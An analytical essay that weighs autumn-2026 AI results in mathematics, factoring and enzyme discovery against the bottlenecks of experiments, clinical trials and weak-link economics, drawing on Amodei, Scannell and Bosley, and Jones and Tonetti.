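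*OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (GeekRadar, 2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing "exotic" spheres. Lean has checked the main result. The original Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman proved in 2002–2003, is a different question about three-dimensional spaces. The six papers on the new result are dated 4 December 2026, so other mathematicians have had no time to build on them.

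OpenAI signs such papers as a company, while Anthropic lists Claude as an author (*What does authorship mean in the age of AI?*, Quanta Magazine, 2026). Thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration, which reserves credit for people.

### A factoring record and a new enzyme system

RSA encryption relies on how hard it is to find the two prime numbers that multiply to give a very large number. RSA Laboratories published a series of such large numbers as challenges, including the 896-bit RSA-896 in 2001. From 2020 until September 2026, the largest anyone had publicly factored had 829 bits.

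The record then fell twice in 16 days, as PostQuantum.com (2026) reports in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. Eric Lu of the software company Cognition factored an 862-bit number with its Devin agent, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored RSA-896 with Claude. The agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics processors and used otherwise idle machines. Anyone can check either answer by multiplying the two factors.

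Weis warned that many organisations with large numbers of these processors could now break 1,024-bit keys. The best general method for factoring a number n takes very roughly

exp(1.92 × (ln n)^(1/3) × (ln ln n)^(2/3))

steps. By this estimate, a 1,024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work as RSA-896. The 2,048-bit numbers in common use take more than 30 billion times as much, so better software for the same method does not threaten them.

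The biological case is less settled. In September Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR. One agent would have had to run continuously for a little over two years to do the same amount of work. As of early October, nobody knew what the system did.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that his team had shared with Claude. *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (CNN, 2026) reports that he did not allege deliberate copying. He thought a likelier explanation was that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not read them, according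 to *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The New York Times, 2026).

### Which human limits the systems overcame

The Riemann proof is the best example of a problem that needed too much knowledge. Tao's first impression was that it used the full power of modern work in several areas of number theory, and few people could master all of them. It also needed a lot of time, since a person writing 100 lines of Lean every working day would take almost 700 years to write 17 million lines.

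A lack of time seems to have been the main obstacle in the other mathematical cases, although this is partly guesswork. The experts on local smoothing already knew the relevant theory, but there are few of them, so the more likely difficulty is that they could try only a limited number of approaches. The same may be true of exotic spheres, where topologists had to examine candidates one at a time.

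| Problem | How long open | Main human limit | How people check an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force | About 90 years | Time | Lean |
| Local smoothing | 35 years | Probably time | Lean |
| Riemann hypothesis | 167 years | Breadth of knowledge | Lean |
| Smooth four-dimensional Poincaré | More than 40 years | Probably time | Lean |
| RSA-896 | 25 years | Time | Multiply the factors |
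| CRISPR-like enzyme system | Not a recognised problem | Breadth of reading | Compare DNA sequences, then test in a laboratory |

None of the cases clearly depended on coordination. The Navier–Stokes agents exchanged 2.7 million messages, but that is only about three per agent per hour, and a much smaller effort soon produced a stronger theorem. No case required parties with opposing interests to agree.

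Some of the six cases are better evidence for the premise than others. People knew how to factor RSA-896 but lacked the programming effort and computing time, so AI seems to have contributed labour more than a new ability. The Copenhagen team's work suggests that biologists could find the enzyme system too. The Riemann hypothesis is much stronger evidence, because generations of mathematicians had tried to prove it and no one doubted that a proof would be valuable.

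### Quick checks and little new data

All five of the other problems had an exact statement and a quick, reliable test for a correct answer. None needed new measurements. Agents could therefore make attempts and discard the failures as fast as computers allowed, and people could trust the final answer before they understood it. The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis also fits this pattern.

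The enzyme search had half of these advantages. The DNA sequences were already in databases, so the agents could find an unusual pattern in less than a day. But learning what the enzymes do takes laboratory work, which the agents could not speed up by reading faster. The same is true of drug development.

AI's results are far weaker where no quick test exists. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60 per cent of the time, against an estimated 77 per cent for people. Random guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between about 40 and 60 per cent, so even the best model barely beat chance. Sarah Wang (2026) repeated the test on newer models in November, in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two scored near chance and one below it. The experts'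 labels are opinions, and a single test in one field cannot establish how well models judge research generally. Still, AI's great progress in mathematics that autumn did not carry over to this kind of judgement.

Williams suggests that models may solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of AI safety, makes a more worrying prediction in a post that Mowshowitz quotes. He expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work for "anything you can definitely test", including making AI better at AI research. The two views are compatible and differ mainly over how much important work can be tested. Choosing which research to do seems to be important work that can't be.

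### The failures behind the record

Companies announce the problems that their models solve but seldom list the ones that their models fail to solve. In August 2026 OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented a "selection" of results on problems that had gone at least ten years without progress. OpenAI's Noam Brown acknowledged that the company had also tried and failed to solve other major problems. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* points out that OpenAI did not disclose how many. An expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems* made a similar complaint about the cost of failed attempts.

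The Navier–Stokes result was also one success among several attempts. OpenAI started on all six open Millennium problems and solved one. That success rate understates the model's ability, because OpenAI took agents off the other five problems once Navier–Stokes looked promising. But anyone who hears only about the success will overestimate what the model can do on request.

OpenAI published a much more useful figure in October, when it released hundreds of results at once. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company's model was given about 4,000 open problems and produced 372 results, a success rate of about 9 per cent. OpenAI counted 63 per cent of the results as full solutions, or about 6 per cent of the problems it tried. Only 42 per cent of the results came with complete Lean proofs. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three results and repaired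 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for frontier mathematics. An earlier announcement had put the success rate at 45 per cent, so a rate means little unless people know how the company chose the problems.

Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each result used between $100 and $1,000 of computing. The October success rate was 9 per cent, which is impressive for problems that specialists had left open. At that rate, OpenAI made about 11 attempts per result. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, each result cost between $1,100 and $11,000 in total, which is still cheap.

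Javier Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, on 67 mathematical problems. It slightly improved the best known solution on 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). Gómez-Serrano thought an expert might have obtained any one of the results in a few months. The system's advantage was that it could work in so many areas at once.

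The cleanest tests choose the problems beforehand. In the First Proof project, mathematicians set the questions and graded the answers of four AI systems. Scientific American summarises the verdict as useful but deeply flawed. Those tests took place in the first half of 2026, before the models behind the autumn's results existed. Epoch AI has since assembled 68 open problems that had no known solution in August, so it can count every failure by models trained before then.

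The Riemann proof is harder than earlier successes to dismiss as a famous problem that happened to be easy for AI because, as Yudkowsky notes, people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the result to watch. The record therefore supports the modest form of the premise, that AI can solve *some* intractable problems. It is much less certain how often AI would succeed on a problem that someone else had chosen, especially outside mathematics.

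### Solving a problem and understanding it

On 11 September 2026, Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as benchmarks. Mathematicians value these problems because attempts to solve them usually produce new theories, so a solution is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. A company that aims directly for a solution may get it without the theory.

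Tao had described how this could happen with Navier–Stokes. He had expected AI to help solve the problem and prepare the field for its next advances. An answer generated mainly by AI might instead stop the problem from leading to new ideas, because people would lose the incentive to work on it. Aenugu shares the concern about understanding and also defends mathematics as worth doing for its own sake. In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) consider whether AI might leave mathematics "solved", as many people have said of chess.

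The autumn's results suggest some replies. People can study a solution after a machine finds it. Alpöge expects mathematicians to simplify his proof massively, perhaps very soon, and the Lean and Mathlib communities look forward to work that explains its new ideas. Machine-made results can also lead to further ones. Alpöge, for example, took OpenAI's result as the starting point of his timeline. And proofs made with AI can be readable. Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu used AI heavily in their proof of an Euler blowup without an outside force, and Tao describes that paper as human-readable.

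OpenAI has partly accepted the criticism. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, it says that it consulted an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study before the October release, and it promises better citations and explanations in future papers.

How much the objection matters depends on what people want from an answer. Someone who wants to read a message encrypted with RSA needs the two factors, but doesn't need to know how the computer found them. Number theorists already believed the Riemann hypothesis, so they wanted a proof mainly for the ideas in it. They now have the proof, but they may not know for years how much they have learned from it.

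## Waiting for data, experiments and clinical trials

Mathematicians can check a proof without running an experiment, but a biologist with a good idea usually has to wait for cells to grow or patients to recover. How much AI can speed up such a field depends on its returns to intelligence, meaning how much more gets done when thinking improves and all else stays fixed. Amodei compares this to an air force, which gains little from extra pilots once it runs out of planes. He names five things that can hold up progress when thinking is plentiful:

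- the speed of the outside world, since a cell culture may need weeks to grow
- the need for data, when nobody has made the relevant measurements
- intrinsic complexity, as in chaotic systems that nobody can predict far ahead
- human constraints, such as laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials
- physical laws, which nobody can change.

Amodei expects AI to find ways around most of these limits eventually. For example, biologists might learn to do in a dish what now requires live animals. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect progress to accelerate most in fields where reasoning or simulation is enough, such as mathematics and computational biology, and less in particle physics and drug development.

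### The case for a tenfold speed-up in biology

Amodei, a former biologist, predicts that powerful AI could deliver 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year, typically a new way to measure or alter living things, and that these discoveries drive more than half of the field's progress. He thinks they could come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers.

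A few people make most of these discoveries, often several each, which suggests that skill matters. Luck is a poor explanation, because if 100 major discoveries fell at random among 10,000 laboratories, there would be only about a 40 per cent chance that even one laboratory made two. But successful laboratories also attract money, equipment and good students, so their later discoveries may owe as much to those as to skill. If exceptional skill is the explanation, the case for large effects from near-human AI is weaker, because thousands of AI systems working at the level of typical researchers might not replace a few brilliant people.

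Amodei also argues that many discoveries could have come years earlier. Besides CRISPR, he points to mRNA vaccines, where promising work lacked support. Katalin Karikó spent years failing to win grants for her research on mRNA, and the University of Pennsylvania demoted her in 1995. The idea already existed, but she lacked funders who believed in it. AI could help funders judge proposals, but it would also greatly increase the number they receive. Hindsight also exaggerates the delays, because we forget the neglected ideas that seemed equally plausible but didn't work.

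His remaining reason is that successful projects were often small and cheap, which suggests that ingenuity mattered more than resources. However, most projects are small. If 1,000 small projects each have a 1 per cent chance of a major discovery and ten large ones each have a 20 per cent chance, the small projects will make ten discoveries on average and the large ones two, even though each large project is far more likely to succeed. Cheap experiments can also take a long time.

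The tenfold estimate still depends heavily on Amodei's judgement of his own field, although none of this refutes it. To see what a tenfold speed-up would take, suppose a project needs 20 rounds of experiments, each with 14 days in the laboratory and 14 days of planning and analysis, for a total of 560 days. If AI eliminated the planning and analysis time, the project would still take 280 days. To finish in 56 days, researchers would also have to learn enough from each round to need only four. A hundredfold speed-up would leave less than six days, which isn't enough for one experiment.

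Amodei reasons similarly. He doubts that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year, because some experiments have to follow others. But he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years if enough projects run in parallel.

Some readers think Amodei is too cautious. In the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, one critic asks how anyone can be confident that there is no way around these bottlenecks when AI would apply far more thought to them than civilisation ever has. Another suggests that humanlike robots could speed up experimentation at least tenfold. Robots would certainly save time that people now spend preparing experiments, but cells would still take as long to grow, so a speed-up that large would have to come mainly from running more experiments at once or finding quicker ones.

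### How far thought can replace observation

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that people make very poor use of the data they already have. In his 2008 story *That Alien Message*, the stars begin to flicker, encoding a picture at one bit per second. The people in the story have an average IQ of 140, and they study the picture for ten years before the next one arrives. From a handful of pictures, they work out the basic physics of another universe. Yudkowsky concludes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame.

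His argument has a mathematical basis. One bit of data can rule out, on average, at most half of the remaining possibilities, so 20 bits could in principle pick out one hypothesis from a million. A single webcam frame contains millions of bits.

But those bits help only if the rival theories disagree about them. Bayes' rule makes this precise. For theories A and B and data D,

(odds of A over B after seeing D) = (odds before) × P(D given A) / P(D given B).

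If both theories make D equally likely, the last fraction is 1 and the odds don't change, however long anyone thinks about D. Near the Earth's surface, Newton's theory and general relativity differ by about one part in a billion, or about a nanometre for an apple that falls one metre. If the webcam image shows a scene one metre high in 1,000 rows of pixels, each row covers a millimetre, about a million times that difference. A sufficiently inventive mind could still get the idea of general relativity from the footage, but could not use the footage to show that it was better than Newton's theory. Yudkowsky acknowledges that Newtonian mechanics might remain the favoured hypothesis.

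The story also shows why new data matters. Its brilliant people have ten years to think about each picture, but they are still left with two theories of the first until the second rules one out. The third picture then forces a major revision of the remaining theory.

Computation is another limit. The ideal method of inference that Yudkowsky describes would consider every possible simple universe, which requires infinite computing power. In *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, a pseudonymous former AI researcher at Amazon and Google Brain objects to stories in which superintelligences instantly do an inconceivable amount of processing and make impossible inferences from almost no data.

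In particle physics, a good theory can go decades without the evidence needed to confirm it. Peter Higgs and others proposed the mechanism behind the Higgs boson in 1964, but physicists did not detect the particle until 2012. In the meantime, theorists developed alternatives that did not include the particle. More thought could not settle whether it existed, because the decisive measurements required an accelerator 27 kilometres around.

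Intelligence can still greatly reduce the number of experiments needed. If a thousand theories are possible and each experiment eliminates half of those that remain, ten experiments are enough to find the right one. Someone who tested the theories one at a time would need about 500 on average. Few real experiments split the theories so evenly, but AI could choose experiments well without waiting for new data.

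### Why faster discovery saves little time

Developing a drug takes 10 to 12 years and about $2 billion, including the cost of failures, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *The Evolving Role of AI in Shifting the Bottleneck* (2024). Researchers first look for a target, usually a protein involved in the disease, and a molecule that acts on it. They test the molecule in cells and animals. In clinical trials, they then check its safety in a small group of people (Phase 1), look for signs that it works in patients (Phase 2), and try to confirm this in a larger group (Phase 3).

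Amdahl's law, which limits what extra workers can do on a partly serial project, applies here too. Suppose a drug takes 12 years, of which 7 are trials. If AI makes the other 5 years of work k times as fast, the overall speed-up is

12 / (7 + 5/k).

Doubling the speed of discovery makes the whole process 1.26 times as fast, and a tenfold increase makes it 1.6 times as fast. Even instant discovery would make it only about 1.7 times as fast. The essay *Is machine learning taking over drug discovery?* estimates that the work before trials takes about a third of the total time, which would lower the limit to 1.5 times.

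The law limits how soon any one drug can arrive but not how many arrive each year. If AI found ten times as many promising molecules and hospitals could test them all, patients would eventually get ten times as many new drugs, after the same seven-year wait. Hospitals could not currently test that many. Bain's *How to Break Through Pharma's Innovation Bottleneck with AI* reports that trials have lengthened by more than a third over the past decade and that over half of trial sites lack capacity. Bain is a consultancy that advises drug companies on such problems, but its figures fit the common complaint that discovery no longer holds the industry back.

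### What fewer failures would achieve

Most drugs that enter trials fail. Wellcome's *Unlocking the potential of AI in Drug Discovery* (2023) puts a drug's chance of getting from Phase 1 to approval at 9 to 14 per cent. AI could therefore do much more by choosing better candidates than by finding candidates sooner.

Suppose 100 candidates enter Phase 1, 50 pass, 15 of those pass Phase 2, and 10 win approval. If better choices doubled the success rate in Phase 2, 30 candidates would reach Phase 3 and 20 would win approval. Companies would run 180 trials instead of 165 and get twice as many drugs, without shortening any trial.

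The inflation-adjusted cost of research per new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, an increase that *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) tries to explain. Over much of that period, DNA sequencing became more than a billion times faster, and the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year grew perhaps 800-fold. If cheaper research were enough to produce more drugs, the cost per drug should have fallen.

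Their explanation is that faster methods help little when the tests poorly predict what will happen in people. They measure a test's predictive validity as the correlation between candidates' scores on the test and their results in patients, where 0 means the test is useless and 1 means it is perfect. They assume that scores and results follow a joint normal distribution and that a company advances only the highest-scoring candidates. If 1 in 100 of the original candidates would work in patients, their model gives the following success rates among the chosen candidates.

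| Predictive validity | Best of 1,000 chosen | Best of 10,000 chosen | Best of 100,000 chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5% | 6% | 7% |
| 0.4 | 14% | 21% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 35% | 46% |
| 0.6 | 35% | 52% | 67% |

Raising the validity from 0.4 to 0.5 helps slightly more than testing ten times as many candidates. With a validity of 0.2, even testing a hundred times as many achieves almost nothing. Several mediocre tests are also worse than one good one. In another of Scannell and Bosley's examples, a company has to screen 14 candidates for each success if it uses a single test with a validity of 0.9, but 70 if it uses three tests with a validity of 0.6.

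Scannell and Bosley suggest that the average validity of the tests in use has fallen over time, because researchers find good treatments where good tests exist and then move on to diseases with bad tests. This is a hypothesis, and companies rarely know how valid their tests are. But it fits other evidence that tests are weak. *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)* cites estimates that other laboratories fail to reproduce 75 to 90 per cent of preclinical results from leading journals.

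Using AI merely to score more molecules moves a company from left to right in the table, while using a more valid test moves it down. Near-human AI could help design such tests, but researchers can only find out how well a test predicts results in people by comparing its predictions with those results. Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* similarly argues that AI needs rich human data, especially from small early studies, before it can propose much better drugs. Some of that data already exists in the records of past trials, including failed ones, and AI could study it without waiting for new patients if the companies that own the records agreed to share them.

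### How AI-designed drugs have done in trials

The early results are encouraging for safety and unclear for effectiveness. ProMarket cites a Boston Consulting Group analysis of about two dozen AI-discovered molecules. Their success rate was 80 to 90 per cent in Phase 1, compared with about half for drugs in general, but only about 40 per cent in Phase 2, which is typical.

Whether 40 per cent is ordinary depends on which industry average it is compared with. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* reports that the research firm PitchBook puts the current Phase 2 average at 29 per cent. At that rate, and with a 50 per cent success rate in Phase 1, about 15 of 100 conventional candidates would reach Phase 3, compared with 34 at the AI companies' rates. If the industry's Phase 2 rate is instead 40 per cent, 20 conventional candidates would reach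 Phase 3, and the AI companies' advantage would come entirely from Phase 1.

PitchBook counted only ten completed trials, which is too few to decide the question. Four succeeded, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 12 to 74 per cent.

The high Phase 1 rate may also have little to do with AI. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* (2026) cites an argument by Bender and colleagues that most of these programmes use familiar biology and kinds of molecule, which are less likely to cause safety problems. This helps a drug pass Phase 1, which mainly tests safety, but doesn't make it likely to work.

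Some drugs have disappointed. Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025) reports that Recursion found its drug for a disorder of blood vessels in the brain safe, but saw little evidence that it worked. *AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) reports that Exscientia stopped a cancer programme after a competitor's data suggested limited effectiveness. Conventional drugs often fail like this, so these cases show only that AI has not removed the usual risk.

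### Rentosertib, from target to Phase 3

The most advanced case is rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs and typically kills patients within two to four years of diagnosis. Insilico Medicine used AI both to pick the drug's target, an enzyme called TNIK, and to design the molecule. The dates from September 2026 onwards are plans the company announced in July 2026 (Proffitt, 2026, *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*).

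| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Insilico identifies the target | End of 2019 |
| It selects a molecule for development | About mid-2021 |
| Phase 1 begins | 2022 |
| Insilico publishes Phase 2a results | 2025 |
| First patient joins Phase 3 | September 2026 |
| Last patient joins Phase 3 | November 2028 |
| First Phase 3 results | December 2029 |
| Approval, if the drug works | September 2030 |

*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) reports that Insilico took about 18 months to get from the target to the molecule for its fibrosis drug. Insilico Medicine (2026) says this stage traditionally takes two and a half to four years, so AI may have saved one to two and a half years. After a company has its molecule, Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters, "you're moving with the speed of traffic".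 Developing the drug should still take almost 11 years in total, so even if AI had done those 18 months of work instantly, the drug would arrive only about 1.2 times as fast.

Much of the remaining time goes into finding patients. Insilico plans to treat each patient for 52 weeks but expects to take 26 months to enroll 320 of them at about 50 sites, or one patient per site every four months. If AI could fill the trial in six months by searching medical records, approval could come 20 months sooner, which is more time than instant discovery would have saved.

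Nobody knows yet whether the drug works. In the Phase 2a trial, 71 patients took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. Among patients who took the highest daily amount as a single dose, the volume of air they could breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres, while in the placebo group it fell by 20. But the groups were small, and given the margins of error reported in AJMC's *AI-derived therapy for IPF shows potential in phase 2a trial*, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of about 10 millilitres to a gain of about 250. *AI Meets IPF* points out that several other drugs for the disease have failed in late trials. Insilico also skipped the larger Phase 2 trial that often comes next, which saves time but makes a late failure more likely.

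### Laboratory tests and automation

A low success rate matters far less in laboratory tests than in clinical trials. Suppose an AI system designs new proteins to bind to a target in the body, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of binding. A laboratory that tests 20 of them has an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one that binds. It can test all 20 together, so the failures cost little. The industry's current success rate in clinical trials is roughly similar, but there it costs billions of dollars. However, binding is only an early step. A protein that binds to its target may still do nothing useful, break down in the blood or provoke the immune system.

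Some AI systems already need few tests to find promising drug molecules. *Cross-disciplinary perspectives on the potential for artificial intelligence across chemistry* describes a project in which the company Atomwise used its AtomNet system on 318 targets. It found strongly active molecules for about 60 per cent of them, after testing an average of 85 molecules per target.

Automated laboratories could run such tests around the clock, speeding up the whole cycle of experiment and analysis. In 2020 Benjamin Burger and colleagues at the University of Liverpool reported that a mobile robot carried out 688 chemistry experiments in eight days. The robot used earlier results to choose each batch and found a mixture of catalysts six times as active as the one it started with.

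Interpreting results can be harder than producing them, and a fast laboratory that checks its results unreliably can add many mistakes to the scientific literature. In 2023 researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that their automated A-Lab had made 41 new materials in 17 days. Other chemists re-examined the data and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials, partly because its software had misread the X-ray measurements.

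The gains also depend on how accurate the software's predictions are. In *DrugGym*, a simulation of automated drug discovery, a programme limited to making 200 molecules succeeded 7 per cent of the time without computer scoring. When software scored 20 molecules for each one made, the success rate rose to 73 per cent. The simulation assumed a fixed level of accuracy for the scoring, and it counted finding a good molecule as success, whether or not the molecule would cure patients.

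### Could trials be shorter?

Amodei thinks that trials are slow mainly because most drugs barely work. Statistics support him. To detect an average benefit of δ when results vary between patients with standard deviation σ, a typical trial needs about

16 × (σ/δ)²

patients in each group. A drug whose benefit is a fifth of the standard deviation needs about 400 patients per group, whereas one with three times the benefit needs about 44. Much better drugs would therefore have much smaller trials.

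That formula covers only benefits. Researchers need about 3,000 patients to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects 1 patient in 1,000, however well the drug works. A larger benefit may justify accepting more risk, as it often does with cancer drugs, but not with a pill that healthy people take for decades.

Amodei gives the mRNA vaccines against Covid-19 as an example of fast trials. They were approved in about nine months, and he thinks it could have taken two. The vaccines worked extremely well, but the trials also had other advantages. Governments paid for manufacturing before the results came in, and infections were so common that Pfizer's trial of about 44,000 people recorded the 170 cases it needed for its final analysis in under four months. Broken bones accumulate much more slowly. Asimov Press reports that Phase 3 trials of osteoporosis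 drugs typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people and follow them for three to five years, and argues that the expense deters investment even though good animal models of the disease exist.

Researchers could save time by measuring something that changes sooner, such as bone density instead of fractures, but the substitute may be misleading. In a four-year trial of fluoride for osteoporosis, published by Lawrence Riggs and colleagues in 1990, bone density in the spine rose by 35 per cent, but spinal fractures did not fall significantly and other fractures became more common. AI might find better substitutes in existing records, but confirming them would take a long trial.

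Better organisation is a safer way to save time. In March 2020 British researchers set up the RECOVERY trial, which tested several Covid-19 treatments at once in ordinary hospitals, with simple paperwork. Within about 100 days it showed that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among the sickest patients by about a third. A new drug could not have moved so quickly, because dexamethasone was old and its side effects were already known. But the trial only needed hospitals and regulators to cooperate, not an advance in intelligence. *AI Versus Eroom's Law* describes a campaign along these lines called Clinical Trial Abundance, whose founder, Ruxandra Teslo, thinks better policy would help more than better technology.

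The outcomes of some treatments take decades to observe. Genewein and colleagues say that even a superintelligence might not be able to cure ageing. Amodei is more hopeful, but he acknowledges that if scientists developed a treatment within ten years that doubled the human lifespan, they might not know by then that it worked, because the first patients would not yet have lived that long.

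## Why solving one hard problem may change the economy little

A treatment that has passed every trial still needs factories to make it, doctors to prescribe it and somebody to pay for it. Most solutions likewise improve one step of a process and leave the others unchanged. This is a problem for the argument's fourth premise, that solving intractable problems would have larger effects than cheaper human labour.

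### Production with weak links

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986 because cold weather had stiffened the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of its booster rockets. Nearly everything else on board worked. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer named a theory of production after the O-rings. In it, a product requires many steps, and doing most of them well is worth little if one fails. A step that limits the whole process is called a weak link.

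Computing has already tested the idea. A desktop computer today has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, explains that computers invert matrices at lightning speed while people still have to decide which matrix to invert. (Charles Jones, of Stanford, is not the Benjamin Jones who studied the burden of knowledge.)

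Economists write the idea as a formula with a constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = [α_1 × Y_1^((σ−1)/σ) + … + α_n × Y_n^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here Y is total output, n is the number of tasks, Y_i is how much of task i gets done, and α_i is a fixed weight for that task's importance. The elasticity σ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If one task becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to another, buyers use about σ per cent more of it relative to the other. At σ = 0 the economy needs tasks in fixed proportions, like wheels and car bodies. Tasks are weak links when σ is below 1.

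### How much output rises when tasks become free

The formula is simplest when σ is 1/2, because the exponent (σ−1)/σ is then −1:

1/Y = α_1/Y_1 + … + α_n/Y_n

In a competitive market, each task's share of total spending equals its share of this sum. Suppose AI makes some tasks free, so that the economy can have unlimited amounts of them, and that those tasks accounted for a share s of spending. Their terms fall to zero and the sum shrinks to (1 − s)/Y. Output therefore rises by a factor of

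1/(1 − s).

If s is 5 per cent, output rises by about 5 per cent. If s is 60 per cent, output rises to 2.5 times its original level. Even infinite productivity at some tasks gives only a finite gain, because the other tasks still limit output.

For other elasticities below 1, the factor is (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)). This assumes that the workers and machines that did the free tasks now sit idle. If they instead move to the remaining tasks and are equally productive there, those tasks get 1/(1 − s) times as many inputs, and the exponent becomes 1/(1−σ). When σ is zero and inputs move, the result is again 1/(1 − s), the limit in Amdahl's law. The table gives new output as a multiple of the old.

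| Share that becomes free | σ = 0.2, inputs fixed | σ = 0.2, inputs move | σ = 0.5, inputs fixed | σ = 0.5, inputs move | σ = 0.75, inputs fixed | σ = 0.75, inputs move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.005 | 1.03 | 1.02 | 1.04 | 1.06 | 1.08 |
| 5% | 1.01 | 1.07 | 1.05 | 1.11 | 1.17 | 1.23 |
| 50% | 1.19 | 2.4 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 60% | 1.26 | 3.1 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 15.6 | 39 |

As σ approaches 1, the gain grows without limit. At 1 or above, making even one task unlimited would make output infinite.

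Software accounts for about 2 per cent of American GDP, so free and unlimited software would raise output by only a few per cent in most cases. Few of the problems that AI has solved affect nearly as large a share of spending.

The assumption about moving inputs matters most when s is large. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a summary of Jones's work by the managing editor of the journal that published it, reports that replacing all cognitive labour, half of the economy's inputs, would raise GDP by 19 per cent. That is the table's figure for σ = 0.2 with fixed inputs, which means that every former accountant and engineer produces nothing. If they could all become equally productive nurses and electricians, output would rise 2.4-fold. The real gain is probably between the two, since many of them could retrain but few would be as good at their new jobs.

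Weak links also make output fall more when a task is damaged than it rises when the task is improved. With an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1/2, unlimited amounts of a task with a 5 per cent share add about 5 per cent to output, but losing nine-tenths of that task cuts output by 31 per cent. Jones warns that weak links may therefore delay AI's benefits while bringing its harms sooner, for example if someone used a capable model to hack the financial system.

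### What past automation suggests

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti used this kind of model in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) to estimate how much automation has contributed to growth and what AI might add. They draw on official figures for American private business from 1950 to 2023, along with records for agriculture and four other industries.

Those figures do not show which tasks machines had taken over, so Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list a hundred or more essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one at different dates. By its estimates, machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023, but capital earned only 42 per cent of income in 2023. This is what we would expect with weak links, because most spending goes to the tasks that remain scarce.

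Their main assumption is that the tasks firms automate next take, on average, at least as much labour as the other tasks people still do. They defend it with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people tend to be easy for machines, and the reverse. They chose an elasticity of 0.3, partly because studies of how easily capital replaces labour mostly find values below 1. They also note that computers' share of income fell from about 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3.0 per cent, even as computing power grew rapidly. With an elasticity above 1, the share should have risen.

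Jones and Tonetti conclude that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they had, private business would have lost 87 per cent of its growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. So a discovery that lets machines take over a new task probably matters much more than one that makes them better at a task they already do well.

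These results depend heavily on ChatGPT's estimates. If automation actually happened at half the estimated pace, machines in private business may have improved only 0.1 points a year faster than people, instead of 3.6.

For projections, the model adds a feedback loop in which automation raises output, more output pays for more research, and research allows more automation. Jones presented updated projections for two scenarios in May 2026. In the first, AI continues the historical pattern of automation. Growth rises from 2 per cent a year towards 3 per cent later this century, and income per person is 4 per cent above its old trend in 2040 and 15 per cent above it in 2060. In the second, called "Moore's Law Everywhere", machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry have. Growth then reaches 7.3 per cent in 2030 and 13 per cent in 2040. Jones and Tonetti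 issued a newer version of the paper in November.

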